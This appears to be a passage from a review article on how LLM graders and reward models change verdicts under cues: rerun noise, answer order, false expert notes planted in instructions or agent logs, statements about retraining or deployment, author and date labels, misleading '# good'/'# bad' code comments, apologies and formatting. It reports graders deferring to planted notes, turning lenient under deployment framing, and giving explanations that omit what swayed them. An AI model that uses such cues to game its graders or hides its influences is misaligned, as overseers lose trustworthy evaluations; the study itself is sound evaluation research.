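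When the graders judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where they chose between two conversations, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A majority vote over the three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy on summaries from 79.4% to 80.6%. Turning off random sampling made its verdicts repeatable but no more accurate, at 79.2%.

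In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of answers of similar quality, 50 times per pair. At the default temperature, about 14% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair. At temperature zero, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate, but two runs on a pair with a 14% minority would disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers in each trial, so order may have caused some of the changes. Keeping the order fixed would have isolated the run-to-run variation.

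Another check is to give a grader the same answer twice, as if it were two answers, and see whether it picks a winner. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. Two graders, each with two versions of the instructions, called all 102 duplicates a tie. In a repeat with two other models, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in 2 of 102 trials under one version of the instructions. In a further test of 485 duplicates, another model never picked a winner.

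Llama-3.1-8B called a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text, but it picked a winner in all 40 trials with two empty answers and in all 40 with answers made of blank spaces. The combined rate of picking a winner, 67%, describes neither kind of input. A training pipeline that sometimes sends empty answers to the grader would need a separate check for this behavior.

### Repeatable verdicts that reverse with order

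Identical answers are an easy test because a grader only has to detect that they match. Usami and colleagues also built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist items, so neither answer should have won. They showed each pair in both orders and sorted the results by what the grader preferred.

| Grader | Same answer both times | Same position both times | A winner in one order only | Tie both times |
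|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs, which means it reversed its preference. Qwen2.5-14B chose a winner almost as often, but in nearly half the pairs it chose the same answer both times, which may reflect a stable preference for something outside the checklist. Counting only false preferences would make the two graders look alike, even though Llama's verdicts contradict each other far more often.

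Repeating a comparison in one order cannot reveal this kind of reversal. A grader that always chose the first answer would agree with itself on every rerun and reverse its preference on every swap. Norman and colleagues measured both properties in 17 graders at temperature zero, with three to five runs per item and each pair in both orders. One of their test sets was JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. These six graders cover the range of results on it:

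| Grader | Agreement across reruns (alpha) | Verdicts reversed by swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same rerun agreement, but swapping the order reversed 18 times as many of Qwen's verdicts. Chance explains very little of this. On average, 98.7% of Qwen's runs matched the majority verdict for the item. Two runs can differ only when at least one departs from the majority, so with the order unchanged, two runs disagreed at most 2.6% of the time.

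Each reversal includes at least one wrong verdict, so Qwen's average accuracy over the two orders could not exceed about 82%. Its measured accuracy was 64.5%.

Most graders depended more on order when the task was harder. The average reversal rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%. One plausible explanation is that a strong grader can work out which JudgeBench answer is correct, while a weaker one can't tell and falls back on position. Norman and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2026 and suppressed the reasoning that some of them normally produce before answering, so those models might do better with reasoning switched on.

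Their results also include a real case of flips that nearly cancel. On MT-Bench, Minimax M2.7's overall preference between positions was only 2 percentage points from an even split, but swapping the order changed 18.1% of its verdicts. Reruns could account for much of this, since the same calculation as for Qwen puts the limit on Minimax's baseline at 11.4%. The 2-point difference alone would therefore hide the flips, but reporting the 18.1% without a baseline would overstate the effect of order.

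Ayyagari's pilot included a small order test on 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rerun flip rate of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair of models, but similar rerun rates show only that chance variation was similar in the two orders, and the overall winner can stay the same while many individual verdicts reverse. Ayyagari concedes that one model was clearly stronger, which could have hidden an effect on close comparisons.

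A grader can also give consistent scores across reruns and still have poor judgment in general. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average scores of nine human raters.

### Splitting the variance

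Flip rates compare two conditions at a time. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, handles many conditions by dividing the variation in scores according to its source. When a grader scores several items under several cues and repeats each grading, every score is a sum:

score = overall mean + item + cue + item-by-cue + rerun

The item term is how far an item's average score lies above or below the overall mean, and the cue term is how much a cue raises or lowers scores on average. The item-by-cue term is how much a cue's effect on one item differs from its average effect. The rerun term is how much the score changes when the same item is graded again with the same cue. If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of the four variances.

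An invented example with two answers shows why the cue and item-by-cue terms affect training differently. Each score is an average over many reruns, so chance variation is negligible.

| | No note | A note with a uniform effect | A note with uneven effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Answer B | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The first note lowers both scores by 2, so under GRPO a group of these two answers keeps its advantages of +1 and −1. The second note lowers one score by 3 and raises the other by 1, so the advantages become −1 and +1, and the policy learns to prefer B over A. Item-by-cue variance is the component that makes training reinforce an answer under one cue and discourage the same answer under another.

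Rerun variance adds noise to each update, and averaging repeated gradings reduces it. Item variance includes the differences between answers that training should reward, but also any mistake the grader makes about an item on every run and under every cue. A high share of item variance therefore doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, this division shows that the net shift can capture only a small part of the cue's effect. In the 200-item example, the average squared change in pass probability was about 0.14. The net shift of 0.12 contributes its square, 0.0144, and the remaining 0.126 comes from differences in how the cue affected each item. Item-by-cue variation therefore makes up about 90% of the cue's effect, even though four times as many verdicts flipped in one direction as in the other. If 20 verdicts had flipped each way, the net shift would have been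 zero and item-by-cue variation would have made up the whole effect.

An experiment with one grader and one prompt cannot separate these terms, and common reliability statistics can conceal the problem. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers for ten points each, and computed KR-20, a traditional measure of how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and would have been almost the same, 0.5231, for a perfect grader. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

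Zhu proposes measuring how much verdicts depend on the wording of the scoring instruction by having the grader score 210 answers under each of three paraphrases. He tested the design on simulated scores, not a real model. One simulated grader always gave the same scores under a given wording but was harsher under some wordings than others. Rerunning it under one wording would give a reliability of exactly 1, whereas the three-wording design detected the variation and put the reliability of a single wording at 0.865 on average. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the middle 90% of estimates across the simulated studies ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. The design also grades each answer only once per wording, so it cannot separate item-by-wording variance from rerun variance without repeated gradings.

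Yagubyan measured the effect of wording on real graders in a small test. Two models each compared ten pairs of answers under two instructions with the same meaning, judging every pair 20 times per instruction. The majority preference changed between instructions in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair. Using majorities removes some of the chance variation, but when a grader is almost evenly divided, two majorities can still differ by chance.

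### Separating the item from the grader

Item response theory, another method from educational testing, treats the quality of an item as a hidden quantity and estimates how the grader turns it into a score. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Their model gives the probability that an item of quality θ scores at least k when the grader uses version v of a prompt:

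P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the quality at which the item has an even chance of reaching score k, and a is how sharply the grader distinguishes items on either side of that point. Each version of the prompt has its own a and set of b values, but θ stays the same, so we can attribute a change in scores to the prompt.

The formula also shows how a uniform change in strictness can affect items unevenly. If a is 2 and the pass threshold b is 0, an item with quality 0.5 passes with probability 0.73, and an item with quality 3 passes with probability above 0.99. If a new wording raises b to 0.5, the first probability falls to 0.50, but the second stays above 0.99. A stricter threshold can only lower pass probabilities, so it cannot produce cue-driven flips in both directions, but a change in a can. If a falls from 3 to 0.5 while b stays at 0, the pass probability of a good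 item (quality 1) falls from 0.95 to 0.62 and that of a bad item (quality −1) rises from 0.05 to 0.38, so the average of the two doesn't change.

Choi and colleagues tested seven models at temperature zero on 20 criteria, 14 for text and 6 for images. They compared each original prompt with three altered versions, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. For each version they calculated how widely the estimated quality varied among items with the same score, and called a grader consistent if this spread differed by less than about 10% across versions. They also required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences between items. No model met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for summaries. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread differed by at least 100% across versions on all six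 image criteria.

These results do not convert into flip rates. The consistency measure compares how precise the scores are under each version, so a wording that made the grader uniformly harsher could reverse many verdicts and still score well on consistency. Zhu objects to the second standard, which Choi and colleagues use to identify models that lack the basic ability to judge. Its measure depends on how much the items differ in quality, so the same grader could fail on a set of similar answers and pass on a more varied one.

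## Cues outside the graded material that change verdicts

The false note in the database migration was in the grader's instructions and didn't change the agent's work. Labels, pictures, other items in the same prompt, and remarks about a score's consequences can also reach a grader without changing the work being graded. Experiments on these cues keep the graded text fixed, so any change in verdict beyond chance must come from the surrounding context.

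### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues ran the note experiment on about 980 items, each a record of an AI agent's work on one task. The tasks came from five datasets and involved databases, files, web research, a command-line terminal and repairs to real software. The datasets' own automatic checks determined whether the agent had succeeded. Four models served as graders, all with tools for inspecting the results.

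Each grader judged each item three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged the item three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. The note claimed that a domain expert had found some requirements unmet if the verdict was a pass, or all of them met if it was a fail. The table shows how many of each grader's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Grader | All items together | Average of the five datasets | Lowest and highest dataset |
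|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 40% | 36%, 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 27% | 6%, 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 39% | 12%, 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 17% | 3%, 27% |

The "up to 40%" in the paper's summary is therefore the average for Opus, and the figure is much higher on some datasets. The 77% is not very precise, since it is 36 of only 47 verdicts.

Some of these reversals would have happened without a note, even though each verdict was the majority of three runs. An item that passes 70% of single runs would still fail 22% of sets of three. Brown and colleagues report no second set of runs without a note, so the rate of reversals without one is unknown. It must be low for Sonnet on software repairs, where only 10 of 393 correct verdicts changed even with the note.

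A weaker note gives a rough control. In it, someone who had only skimmed the work said it might be incomplete. This note overturned 8% of correct verdicts, while the expert's note overturned 26% in the same setup. The 18-percentage-point difference must come from the stronger wording. Brown and colleagues also treat the 8% as evidence that a casual remark sways graders, because the rate was above zero for every grader and dataset. But chance alone would also produce rates above zero.

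Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many verdicts change. The note made 78 of Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong and 81 of its wrong verdicts correct, which changed 16% of its verdicts but moved its accuracy only from 74.7% to 75.1%. It made 287 of Opus's correct verdicts wrong and 150 of its wrong verdicts correct, and Opus's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%.

### Which parts of the note matter

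To find out which features of a note influence the grader, Brown and colleagues used a finer measure than pass or fail. Sonnet checked failed work for seven or nine kinds of error, marking each as present or absent. They then added a note saying that the work contained all of them, and measured the share of previously unmarked errors that the note led Sonnet to mark. If Sonnet marked 2 of 12 errors without the note and 8 with it, the note accounted for 6 of the remaining 10, or 60%.

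| Feature of the note | Share of remaining errors marked |
|---|---|
| States that the errors are present | 65% |
| Asks the grader to check for them | 22% |
| Source: domain expert | 80% |
| Source: unspecified | 62% |
| Source: automated checker | 54% |
| Source: earlier AI grader | 38% |
| "Definitely" | 62% |
| "Likely" | 41% |
| "Possibly" | 22% |

A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a neutral placebo of equal length. The claim itself therefore matters more than the extra text or the mention of an expert. A claim still has more effect when attributed to an authority, and it has less effect when attributed to a machine than when given no source. The placebo test covered only Sonnet and only this measure, so the pass-or-fail verdicts still lack a baseline.

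The position of the note also mattered. The strongest wording had an effect of 77% when placed in the grader's instructions, 66% in a message after the agent's log, and 43% inside the log. Repeating it 25 times in the log did not increase the effect (42%).

On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. The rates were 61% and 34% for database tasks, and 28% and 5% for terminal tasks. For software repairs the order was reversed, with claims of failure overturning 21% and claims of success 36%. Brown and colleagues suspect that graders are less easily persuaded to withdraw a pass on software repairs because the agent has already run tests. Another possible reason is that the graders had seen this widely used dataset in training.

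They also suggest that graders resist a note better when they can verify the work directly. Their figures support this only in part. Averaged over the four graders, database tasks had the highest rate of overturned verdicts (50%), even though a grader can check the work by counting the rows. Web research, where evidence is often out of reach, had about the same rate as software repairs with executable tests (21% and 22%).

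### How the graders went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds by comparing each grader's work with and without the note. One is over-trust, in which the grader makes similar checks and reaches the same conclusion as it did without the note, but then overrides it, as in the migration. Another is hallucination, in which the grader invents a fact or a requirement. For example, one task asked for three distinct, non-empty editing macros, and the grader lowered its score from 100 to 88 because two were not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

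The third kind is under-investigation. An agent was supposed to analyse a company database with 300,024 employees but built its own 12-row table and analysed that instead. When the grader saw no note, it queried the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When it saw a note claiming success, it examined only the 12-row table and gave 95.

Over-trust made up 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of those by Claude Opus, while the other two graders' failures were spread more evenly over the three kinds. The paper gives the Opus version as 4.7 in the main experiments, but as 4.6 where it reports the 75% and where it describes the sample behind these shares. The shares cover scores for qualities such as completeness and reasoning as well as pass-or-fail verdicts.

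Three language models sorted the reversals by majority vote, and three people checked 97 of the pass-or-fail reversals without seeing the models' labels. The people classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models' labels matched theirs in 74% of cases, but the models classed 26 reversals as hallucinations, compared with 9 for the people. Over-trust is probably more common on pass-or-fail verdicts than the automatic labels indicate.

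For the two Claude graders, verdicts changed more often in runs with more steps of investigation (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). For the other two, they changed less often in longer runs. Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting the Claude graders to investigate more thoroughly would not fix the problem. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the graders determined the length of their own investigations. Difficult items probably both take more steps and have less stable verdicts, and a conflict between the note and a grader's own findings may lead it to keep checking.

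### Telling the grader what its scores will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a cue that, unlike an expert's note about the work, concerns only what happens after grading. They told graders that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently withdrawn, or that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users. Graders in the baseline condition received no such information.

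Three graders judged the same 1,520 answers under all four conditions, for 18,240 judgments. Some answers were safe, some were refusals, some were overtly harmful and some were borderline, such as an accurate account of which household chemicals react dangerously, with no safety advice. The most prominent result is for a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on borderline answers to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when it read that high scores would lead to deployment. (The paper's discussion attributes the 23.3% to the threat of withdrawal, but the rate in that condition was 30.8%.)

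Gupta and colleagues infer a general bias towards leniency. They divide the results for two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, type of answer and consequence. They report that the share of answers marked unsafe fell or stayed the same in 58 cells, which would be very unlikely if each cell had an even chance of going either way. The figures in their appendix show 46 decreases, 10 cells with no change and 16 increases, which makes the count 56 rather than 58. Unchanged cells are not evidence of leniency, so the 46 decreases should be compared with the 16 increases.

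The coin-toss calculation has a further problem, because Gupta and colleagues ran the baseline only once and compared all three consequences with it. If a grader happened to be strict in that run, all three cells would show leniency. Averaging the three cells that share a baseline leaves 24 independent comparisons, of which 17 moved towards leniency, 5 moved towards strictness and 2 did not move. A fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided towards leniency less than 1% of the time, so the result still holds. But it depends on HarmBench, where 11 comparisons moved towards leniency and none towards strictness. On WildGuard, 6 moved towards leniency and 5 towards strictness.

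The average shift is also smaller than reported. Gupta and colleagues report 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, depending on the grader and the consequence. The cells in the appendix average 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard, or 1.6 overall. On a third benchmark of ordinary questions, which the count of 72 excludes, every grader marked more refusals unsafe under every consequence.

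Even on HarmBench, something other than the stated consequences may have made the graders more lenient. The baseline instruction was a single short sentence, while every other condition added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and there was no placebo paragraph for comparison. Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make graders stricter, since an unsafe model would reach millions of people, and they attribute the leniency they found to a trained habit of avoiding conflict. A simpler possibility is that any added paragraph about safety evaluation makes these graders flag less, which would also explain why opposite consequences had similar effects.

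### Labels for author and date

Labels attached to the answers have larger effects. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Invented labels dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, or named a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source as the author. The graders saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

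GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950. The researchers call this 30-point difference a verdict shift rate and define it as the share of verdicts that reverse, but it measures the net change. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more did if any changed in the opposite direction. Swapping the label "expert" with "unknown source" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and swapping "human" with "unknown source" shifted them by 7.

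*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier design to six graders and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It found that swapping the date labels on stories shifted choices by 9 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 71 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Labels describing authors as "educated" or "uneducated" produced shifts of 8 points (GPT-4o) to 74 points (Qwen3-235B). Gender labels shifted choices by 6 points or less, with no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels also had small, mixed effects.

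The gender labels serve as a control, although the researchers did not design them as one. They had the same format and position as the date labels, so the presence of a label alone cannot explain a 71-point shift. The graders responded to what the label implied about quality. A date might be useful evidence about a factual answer that the grader cannot check, but it is hard to see why being written in 2025 would make a story better. Several of these graders are from 2024, and newer models may respond less.

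### Whether explanations mention the cue

If graders reliably disclosed what had moved them, developers could find affected verdicts by reading the explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the short explanations mentioned a label. The later experiments had more varied results, and these five combinations show how loosely mention and influence are connected:

| Grader | Label and material | Net shift | Explanations that mention the label |
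|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date, factual questions | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, factual questions | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity, factual questions | 3 points | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Gender, factual questions | 2 points | 0% |

Dates shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B about equally on factual questions, but only Qwen mentioned them in its explanations. Qwen also mentioned ethnicity in nearly half its explanations, with almost no net effect on its choices. Searching explanations for labels such as dates or ethnicity would therefore miss many affected verdicts and flag many unaffected ones. Averaged over graders and labels, 10% of explanations mentioned the label on factual questions and 2% on stories, although the labels shifted verdicts more on stories.

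These explanations were brief justifications, which leave little room for doubts about a label. The graders in the expert-note experiment wrote long records of their investigations, and when they trusted the note too much, the record often shows the conflict openly. The migration grader, for example, wrote that it was deferring to the expert. The note also made a direct claim about the verdict, which a grader can hardly ignore when its own evidence contradicts it.

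Gupta and colleagues also searched the full reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 model for signs that it had considered the consequences of its scores. They report no sign in 4,560 judgments and conclude that the bias is invisible to anyone who monitors the reasoning. But they searched by keyword, which can miss a paraphrase. The lack of any matches is also suspicious, because the keywords included "consequence" and "production". A model reasoning about thousands of answers, many of them about crime and dangerous chemicals, should sometimes use such words by coincidence. The search may have failed, and running it on a few passages known to contain the keywords would have tested this. The appendix also lists fewer judgments than the total implies, with between 9 and 13 results from this grader for the benchmark of ordinary questions, where there should be 80.

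### Pictures, neighbouring items and metadata

A cue can change verdicts without favouring either one. In Omar and colleagues' experiment with figurative and literal phrases, an irrelevant picture changed about 20% of the labels without changing overall agreement with people. As a control, the researchers left the picture in place and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels. All 13 graders changed more labels when a picture was added than in this control, though for some the difference was small. GPT-5.2 changed 10.0% with a matching picture, 9.1% with a misleading one and 7.7% in the control.

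Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were towards the meaning that the picture showed. Among the seven graders closest to human annotators, 71% of the changes stayed on the same side of the line between literal and figurative, for instance from "fully figurative" to "weakly figurative". The pictures seem to have affected how graders made fine distinctions rather than given them an interpretation. However, both pictures showed a meaning of the phrase, so the experiment does not show whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect.

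When a grader judges several items in one prompt, the other items can affect its verdict on each one. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports experiments that changed an item's neighbours but not the item itself. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9–26% of decisions on the item, and replacing only the verdicts the grader had already given them changed 7–23%. Lowering those earlier verdicts by one level changed 8–54%, while shuffling them changed 5–19%, so the grader was responding to the harshness of the earlier verdicts as well as their presence. A developer who grades answers in batches to save money would therefore make each answer's reward depend partly on which answers came before it.

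When Weng and colleagues added administrative details such as version tags, audit timestamps and evaluator IDs to a safety policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed. But Alloula and colleagues, as described earlier, found that irrelevant explanations barely affected most safety graders' overall performance.

### The wording of a safety grader's instructions

The grader's instructions are also outside the graded material, and benchmark designers often treat them as a fixed technical detail. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the grader to examine a response claim by claim, and half told it to judge the response as a whole. Half of each group also gave the grader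 the role of an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

The grader applied every version to six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. Depending on the version, the share of responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. The wording mattered more than the choice of method and role. Averaged over the six models, the gap between the strictest and most lenient versions was 13.4 points, and wordings within a single combination of method and role could differ by 10.8 points.

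Zhang ran each version once, at temperature zero, so there is no direct measure of run-to-run variation. But chance probably doesn't explain the differences between wordings, because the third wording was the strictest in all four combinations for DeepSeek V3. No people labelled the responses, so it is unknown which wording is most accurate. The wording also changed the ranking of models with similar scores, though DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe and MiniMax M2 the safest almost throughout.

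A second experiment used three different graders, and GLM-5 marked 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet. This does not show that GLM-5 is stricter, because it used only the third wordings, which had already made Sonnet strict.

### Comparing the effects

These figures are difficult to rank because they count different things.

| Cue | Size of the effect | What the figure counts |
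|---|---|---|
| Swapped date or education labels on stories | 8 to 74 points | Net change in how often the first story wins |
| False expert note | 11% to 38%, by grader | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
| Picture beside a sentence | About 20% | Labels that changed, out of four possible labels |
| Reworded safety instructions | 2 to 24 points, by model graded | Gap between the strictest and most lenient of 12 versions |
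| Consequences of the score | 1.6 points on average, 9.8 in the most affected HarmBench group | Net change in answers marked unsafe |

The label experiments compare a cue favouring one text with a cue favouring the other, so adding a single label to an unlabelled pair would probably have a smaller effect. The figure for reworded instructions is the largest gap among 12 versions, and a typical pair would differ less. The net figures also leave out reversals that cancelled each other out. With these reservations, cues that imply something about quality, such as an expert's opinion or an author's education, have clearly shifted verdicts more than statements about the consequences of a score.

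### Why borderline items move most

Differences between items can matter as much as differences between cues. In the item response model described earlier, a uniform change in strictness moved uncertain verdicts more than secure ones. For a small cue that lowers the logarithm of the odds of a pass by d, the change in the pass probability p is approximately

change = −d × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the verdict becomes certain in either direction.

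The experiment on consequences fits this pattern. Averaged over both safety benchmarks, all three graders and all three consequences, the share marked unsafe fell by 3.6 percentage points for borderline answers, 1.5 for overtly harmful ones, 0.9 for safe ones and 0.3 for refusals. The drop for refusals was small partly because graders marked almost none of them unsafe to begin with, so the rate could hardly fall further.

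In Zhang's results, the share of responses marked harmful varied across the 12 versions by 39.6 points for copyright requests, by 1.6 to 5.4 points for five other categories, and not at all for harassment. Copyright requests are a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for up to 9.9 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and a slight change in strictness can change the verdict.

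The graders also reversed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones after seeing the expert's note. Opus changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its correct ones, while Sonnet changed 33% and 11%. The other two graders showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that graders make more of their mistakes on close calls, although a wrong verdict may also be easier to abandon because the evidence points the other way.

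In one borderline web-research item, the agent had to identify five instruments in a museum, and it called one a huqin where the museum called it an erhu. An erhu is a type of huqin, so the answer was imprecise rather than plainly wrong. Sonnet passed the work in two of three runs without a note, but failed it in all three runs with a note claiming failure, even though it found the same facts.

Verdicts can change even on clear cases. Weng and colleagues used items that human annotators had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard, and called an item clear if the two labels agreed. Between 18% and 43% of the reversals they observed were on clear items after a rewrite that preserved the policy's meaning. A strong enough cue can also outweigh good evidence, as the expert's note did in the migration.

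## Cues in wording and layout that change verdicts

Adding a false note from an expert doesn't change the agent's work, so any change in the verdict comes from the note or from chance. But typing errors, apologies and layout are part of the graded text, so an experimenter has to rewrite the text to test them, which may change its quality as well as its style. If a grader gives a paraphrase a lower score, the grader may be inconsistent or the paraphrase may be worse.

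Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by using changes that preserve meaning by definition, such as writing 1/2 as 0.5. They can also make the same change to both answers in a comparison, so both lose about the same amount of quality, or have people or other models check each rewrite. Skipping this check is risky. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had two models compare some published rewrites with the originals. In one set, which added a fake quotation to each answer, only 6% of the rewrites passed.

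### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Mathematical answers allow the cleanest test. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit cited in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, changed the form but not the value of 4,990 reference answers, for instance by adding a space or a full stop, or by writing a fraction differently. The four checking programs it tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Because the values were unchanged, every rejection was an error, and nobody had to label the results.

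The two extremes come from slightly different sets of answers, because Xin scored each program only on the forms it is said to handle. With the excluded forms added back, the range is about 42% to 87% on the same 31,266 rewrites.

Most of the failures were trivial. Two of the programs, both configurations of the math-verify library, accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction when a full stop or a line break followed it. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

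Another program never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed on 12.7% of them. If a training pipeline records a crash as a reward of 0, the policy gets the same signal as from a rejection. (This program also accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000, because it ignores differences of up to one part in 10,000.)

These rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in training, since a policy will not produce all of Xin's variants equally often. But Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 real responses that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of rejection were differences in language, formatting or notation.

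### Small edits that change a reward model's ranking

Reworded prose may not keep its meaning exactly, so Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether a reward model still ranks the better of two answers higher after a small change. They started from RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and applied 28 transformations. Nine use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Ten imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and mistakes in speech recognition. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

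The templates preserve the meaning by design. For three of the noisier methods, the researchers required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a separate language model. Another language model wrote the paraphrases. The researchers checked some rewrites by hand but could not guarantee that all were equivalent.

One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark", paraphrased as "Shark and dolphin", and the worse answer lists three animals. The table shows how often two of the ten reward models ranked the better answer higher, before and after several changes. The first model gives each answer a score, and the second names the better answer.

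| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

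In the last two rows, adding the same comment to both programs serves as a control. It made no difference to these two models, but misleading comments made both prefer the wrong program most of the time. Eight of the ten models fell below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The benchmark has a flaw in its mathematics problems, where every correct solution gives the final answer in a box and every wrong one gives it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models tended to score correct solutions lower and wrong ones higher. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 1. As with the swapped date labels, removing the cue would probably have a smaller effect than swapping it.

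Accuracy is a net figure here too, so the drops may understate how many rankings reversed. When both programs had the comment "# bad", QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70% to 91%, so the comment reversed at least a fifth of its rankings.

Some changes shifted the scores a lot without changing the ranking, which can still alter the advantages under GRPO. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which made it less sensitive to the other changes.

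### Apologies, citations and storytelling

Graders that judge safety are sensitive to phrases that often accompany safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven language models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the two answers were the same except for a single added feature, so the right verdict was a tie. One such feature was an apology, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", placed before the full original answer.

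A second test was closer to normal use. The researchers took 2,303 pairs of answers from different models, added the feature to every answer on one side, and measured how much that side's win rate changed. The table gives the median change across the eleven graders in percentage points, with the lowest and highest in brackets. A positive number means the feature helped.

| Feature | Against the same answer without it | In an ordinary comparison |
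|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | 48 (−49 to 97) | 6 (−8 to 15) |
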